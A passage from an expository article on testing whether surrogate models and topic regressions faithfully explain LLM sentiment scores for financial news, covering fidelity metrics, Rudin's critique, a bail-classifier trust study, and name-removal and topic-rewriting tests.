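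The often-quoted figures overstate how much better models agree on answers (0.718) than on what drives those answers (0.451). Across all the questions, much of the correlation in log-odds arises because two competent models both give high log-odds to the true ones and low log-odds to the false ones. Among questions with the same correct answer, the gap between the two kinds of agreement nearly closes. It reverses when both models are also right, but that selection leaves only log-odds of one sign, and a narrower range usually lowers a correlation. An attribution fidelity of around 0.45 is still low for anyone who wants to use one model to explain another.

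In a further experiment, they reworded the general instructions that precede each question on ANLI, a benchmark that asks whether one statement follows from another. More structured instructions raised the average prediction fidelity from 0.385 to 0.480. But the resulting shifts in answers were only weakly correlated across models, with an average squared correlation of 0.092.

The open model Qwen 2.5-14B, used as a surrogate for GPT-4o on BoolQ, was a better guide on some prompts than on others. On the third of prompts where Qwen's own answer depended most heavily on one sentence of the passage, it identified the sentence that most affected GPT-4o's answer 82 per cent of the time. Chance would give 29 per cent, and choosing the sentence with the most words in common with the question gave 63 per cent. On the remaining prompts, Qwen's rate was 47 per cent. Qwen's confidence in its answer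 did not help to identify the prompts where it was a better guide.

These figures don't apply to a topic regression, which an analyst fits directly to the LLM's scores, but the same method can be used to test one. The analyst can edit some documents, compare the change the surrogate predicts with the change in the LLM's score, and compute a squared correlation across the edits. Deleting words would be a poor edit, since a topic surrogate predicts no change unless the document moves to another topic. Rewriting a document to be about a different subject would be a fairer test.

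Pooling also matters here, and its effect is more extreme for topics because all of a topic surrogate's R-squared comes from differences between groups. However, pairs of LLMs with higher prediction fidelity nearly always had higher attribution fidelity, with a rank correlation of 0.94. If something similar holds for topic regressions, R-squared is a sensible way to choose between two surrogates, even though its level doesn't show how well either would predict the effect of an edit.

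### Rudin's objection

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects to explaining one model with another. A perfectly faithful explanation would equal the original model and make it unnecessary, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the original 90 per cent of the time is wrong the other 10 per cent, and a user who doesn't know which cases those are can't rely on it for any particular case. This objection applies far more strongly to a topic surrogate with an R-squared of 0.35.

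Rudin considers it more important that a model that closely copies another's output may use entirely different features. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's output, found that race mattered after allowing for age and criminal history, and alleged that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin answers that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear. If ProPublica's linear model misrepresented the effects of age and criminal history, race could have accounted for some of the error because it is correlated with both. COMPAS might then depend on race only through those correlations.

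She recommends using a readable model from the start. She reports that three rules based on age and past crimes predict reoffending as accurately as COMPAS. This approach is harder to apply to news headlines, because her case is strongest for data that already has meaningful columns. Replacing GPT-4 with a topic surrogate would remove the need for an explanation, but would also discard the 65 per cent of the variance that the topics don't explain, which may include whatever makes the scores useful.

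#### Summaries instead of explanations

Rudin also suggests replacing the term "explanations" with "summaries of predictions" or "trends". A topic regression can easily fit these terms, even if it predicts individual headlines badly.

Such a summary is useful for auditing. An auditor who sees a coefficient of −1.137 on reverse stock splits can read the 201 headlines in that topic. For some questions, the summary is enough. If a regulator asks whether an LLM gives lower scores to news about small companies, the difference in average scores is the answer, whatever caused it.

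But a summary can't rule out problems with a model, because it gives no information about features the analyst left out. Lakkaraju and Bastani showed how easily readers forget this. They asked 41 law students whether they would trust the bail classifier enough to deploy it, after showing each student either the classifier's own rules or one of the surrogates. In an earlier survey, the students had objected most to the use of race and gender, and had most wanted the model to consider past jail terms and missed court dates.

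| What the students saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Would trust the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier itself | Yes | No | 9.1% |
| Surrogate with both pairs of features | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| Surrogate with neither pair | No | No | 70% |
| Surrogate with only the wanted pair | No | Yes | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between 10 and 70 per cent is too large to dismiss. The researchers had told the students beforehand that the explanations were correlational, not causal. Calling a surrogate a summary may therefore do little good if it omits the features readers care about. In a small follow-up, six other students could explore several explanations of the same classifier, including ones organised by race or gender, and only one trusted the classifier. For an LLM that scores news, the equivalent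 would be to report results by company name and size alongside the topics, even if these add little to the fit.

### Tests that change the text

To support the claim that a topic causes a score, an analyst has to change the topic and see whether the score changes. This is much harder with real text than with Han and colleagues' invented patients. Names are the easiest feature to alter, and they are also a likely alternative explanation for the score.

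#### Removing company names

Studies of gender bias often swap "he" for "she", but a company name has no opposite. Nakagawa, Hirano and Fujimoto (2024), in *Evaluating Company-specific Biases in Financial Sentiment Analysis using Large Language Models*, therefore compare a score given with the name to a score given without it:

$$\beta = s_{\text{with name}} - s_{\text{without name}}.$$

Seven LLMs rated Japanese companies' descriptions of their own results on a scale of 1 to 5. A positive $\beta$ means the company's name raises the rating. Removing the name takes some care, because it has to come out of the description as well as the question. The sample text, from Nissan, mentions "the Nissan Group" in its second sentence.

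Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, replaced names in news headlines with "Blahblahblah" and had GPT-3.5 score the original and altered headlines using Lopez-Lira and Tang's prompt. One headline announced that Pfizer would buy Allergan for $160 billion. GPT-3.5 rated it bad for Allergan when the name was included and good when it was replaced. The deal collapsed six months later, and Glasserman and Lin suggest that GPT-3.5 may have learned this in training.

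Their results for Thomson Reuters headlines about large companies imply that removing the company's name changed 13 per cent of the scores in the period covered by GPT-3.5's training data, and 10 per cent afterwards. In the earlier period, about three-quarters of the changes were from positive or negative to neutral. Some of the changes could be variation between runs, although a temperature of 0 should have kept that small.

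The same calculation gives 28 per cent for a second set of headlines, collected from the web, but this figure is doubtful. It includes a group of headlines for which the original score was supposedly right and the anonymous score wrong. Opposite scores should give opposite returns, but the averages are 2.78 per cent for the original scores and −0.04 per cent for the anonymous ones. Most of the anonymous scores in that group were probably neutral or missing, and the same error may have inflated the count of changes elsewhere in the table.

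An analyst could connect this test to a topic surrogate by keeping the topics fixed and regressing the difference between the two scores on them. Each coefficient would show how much of the original topic coefficient disappears when the names are removed. In the first Norvik example, removing the name would change the original coefficient on recalls from −1.2 to zero if the LLM responded only to the name, and leave it at −1.2 if the LLM responded only to recalls.

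Removing a name without changing anything else is difficult. A headline about a new iPhone is obviously about Apple, so Glasserman and Lin also looked up and replaced up to 20 products for each company. Even so, one of their examples hides "Microsoft" and "Xbox" but leaves the video game "Halo Infinite", which still identifies Microsoft. A more aggressive tool they tried often deleted important content. The replacement string could also have had its own effect, though other meaningless strings gave similar results.

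#### Rewriting the topic

Changing a headline's subject is harder, because the subject makes up most of the headline.

1. Choose headlines from one topic, such as reverse stock splits, and rewrite each as a share buyback at the same company, with a similar length and style.
2. Rewrite the same headlines a second time without changing the subject. This shows how much the score moves just because someone has reworded the text.
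3. Check that the topic model assigns both versions to the intended topics, and have readers who don't know the purpose compare their tone.
4. Score both versions and average the difference.

Suppose the surrogate's coefficients are +0.6 for buybacks and −0.9 for reverse splits, so it predicts that rewriting a reverse split as a buyback will raise the model's output by 1.5. If the output rises by 1.4 on average, the coefficients are a good guide to the effect of the subject. If it rises by only 0.5, most of the gap between the two topics comes from something the rewriting held constant, such as the kind of company that tends to announce each event.

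Some features can't be held constant even in principle. A reverse split is usually a sign of trouble, so a cheerful headline about one would be unusual. Forcing the tone to match produces text unlike anything in the dataset, and Chlenski and colleagues raise the same concern about deleting sentences. If the analyst lets the tone change, the test measures the combined effect of the subject and its usual tone. Either effect can be useful to measure, but the analyst has to say which one the test measured.

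#### Planting a known bias

An analyst can also test the surrogate by deliberately biasing the LLM. For example, the analyst can add a prompt instruction to rate lawsuits more harshly and measure directly how far the scores on lawsuits fall. The surrogate's coefficient on lawsuits should fall by about the same amount, and the other coefficients should barely change. A harder test is to bias the LLM against one company whose news is concentrated in a single topic. If only that topic's coefficient changes, the surrogate has detected the bias but attributed it to the wrong feature.

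The bail experiment was in effect a test of this kind. The planted bias was based on race and gender, and two of the three surrogates failed to show it. Lakkaraju and Bastani had deliberately kept race and gender out of those two, but a topic surrogate leaves out everything except topics by design.

#### Predicting a new corpus

Finally, an analyst can keep the topics and coefficients fixed and use them to predict scores for another year or another news source. Accurate predictions support the claim that the pattern holds elsewhere. They support a causal claim only if the features that occurred together in the first corpus occur separately in the second. If Norvik still issued every recall in the following year, the surrogate would predict the scores well whether recalls or the name Norvik caused the low scores. If most of the recalls came from other carmakers, the surrogate would predict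 −0.8 for those articles, and an average LLM score near 0.4 would show that the LLM had been responding to the name.
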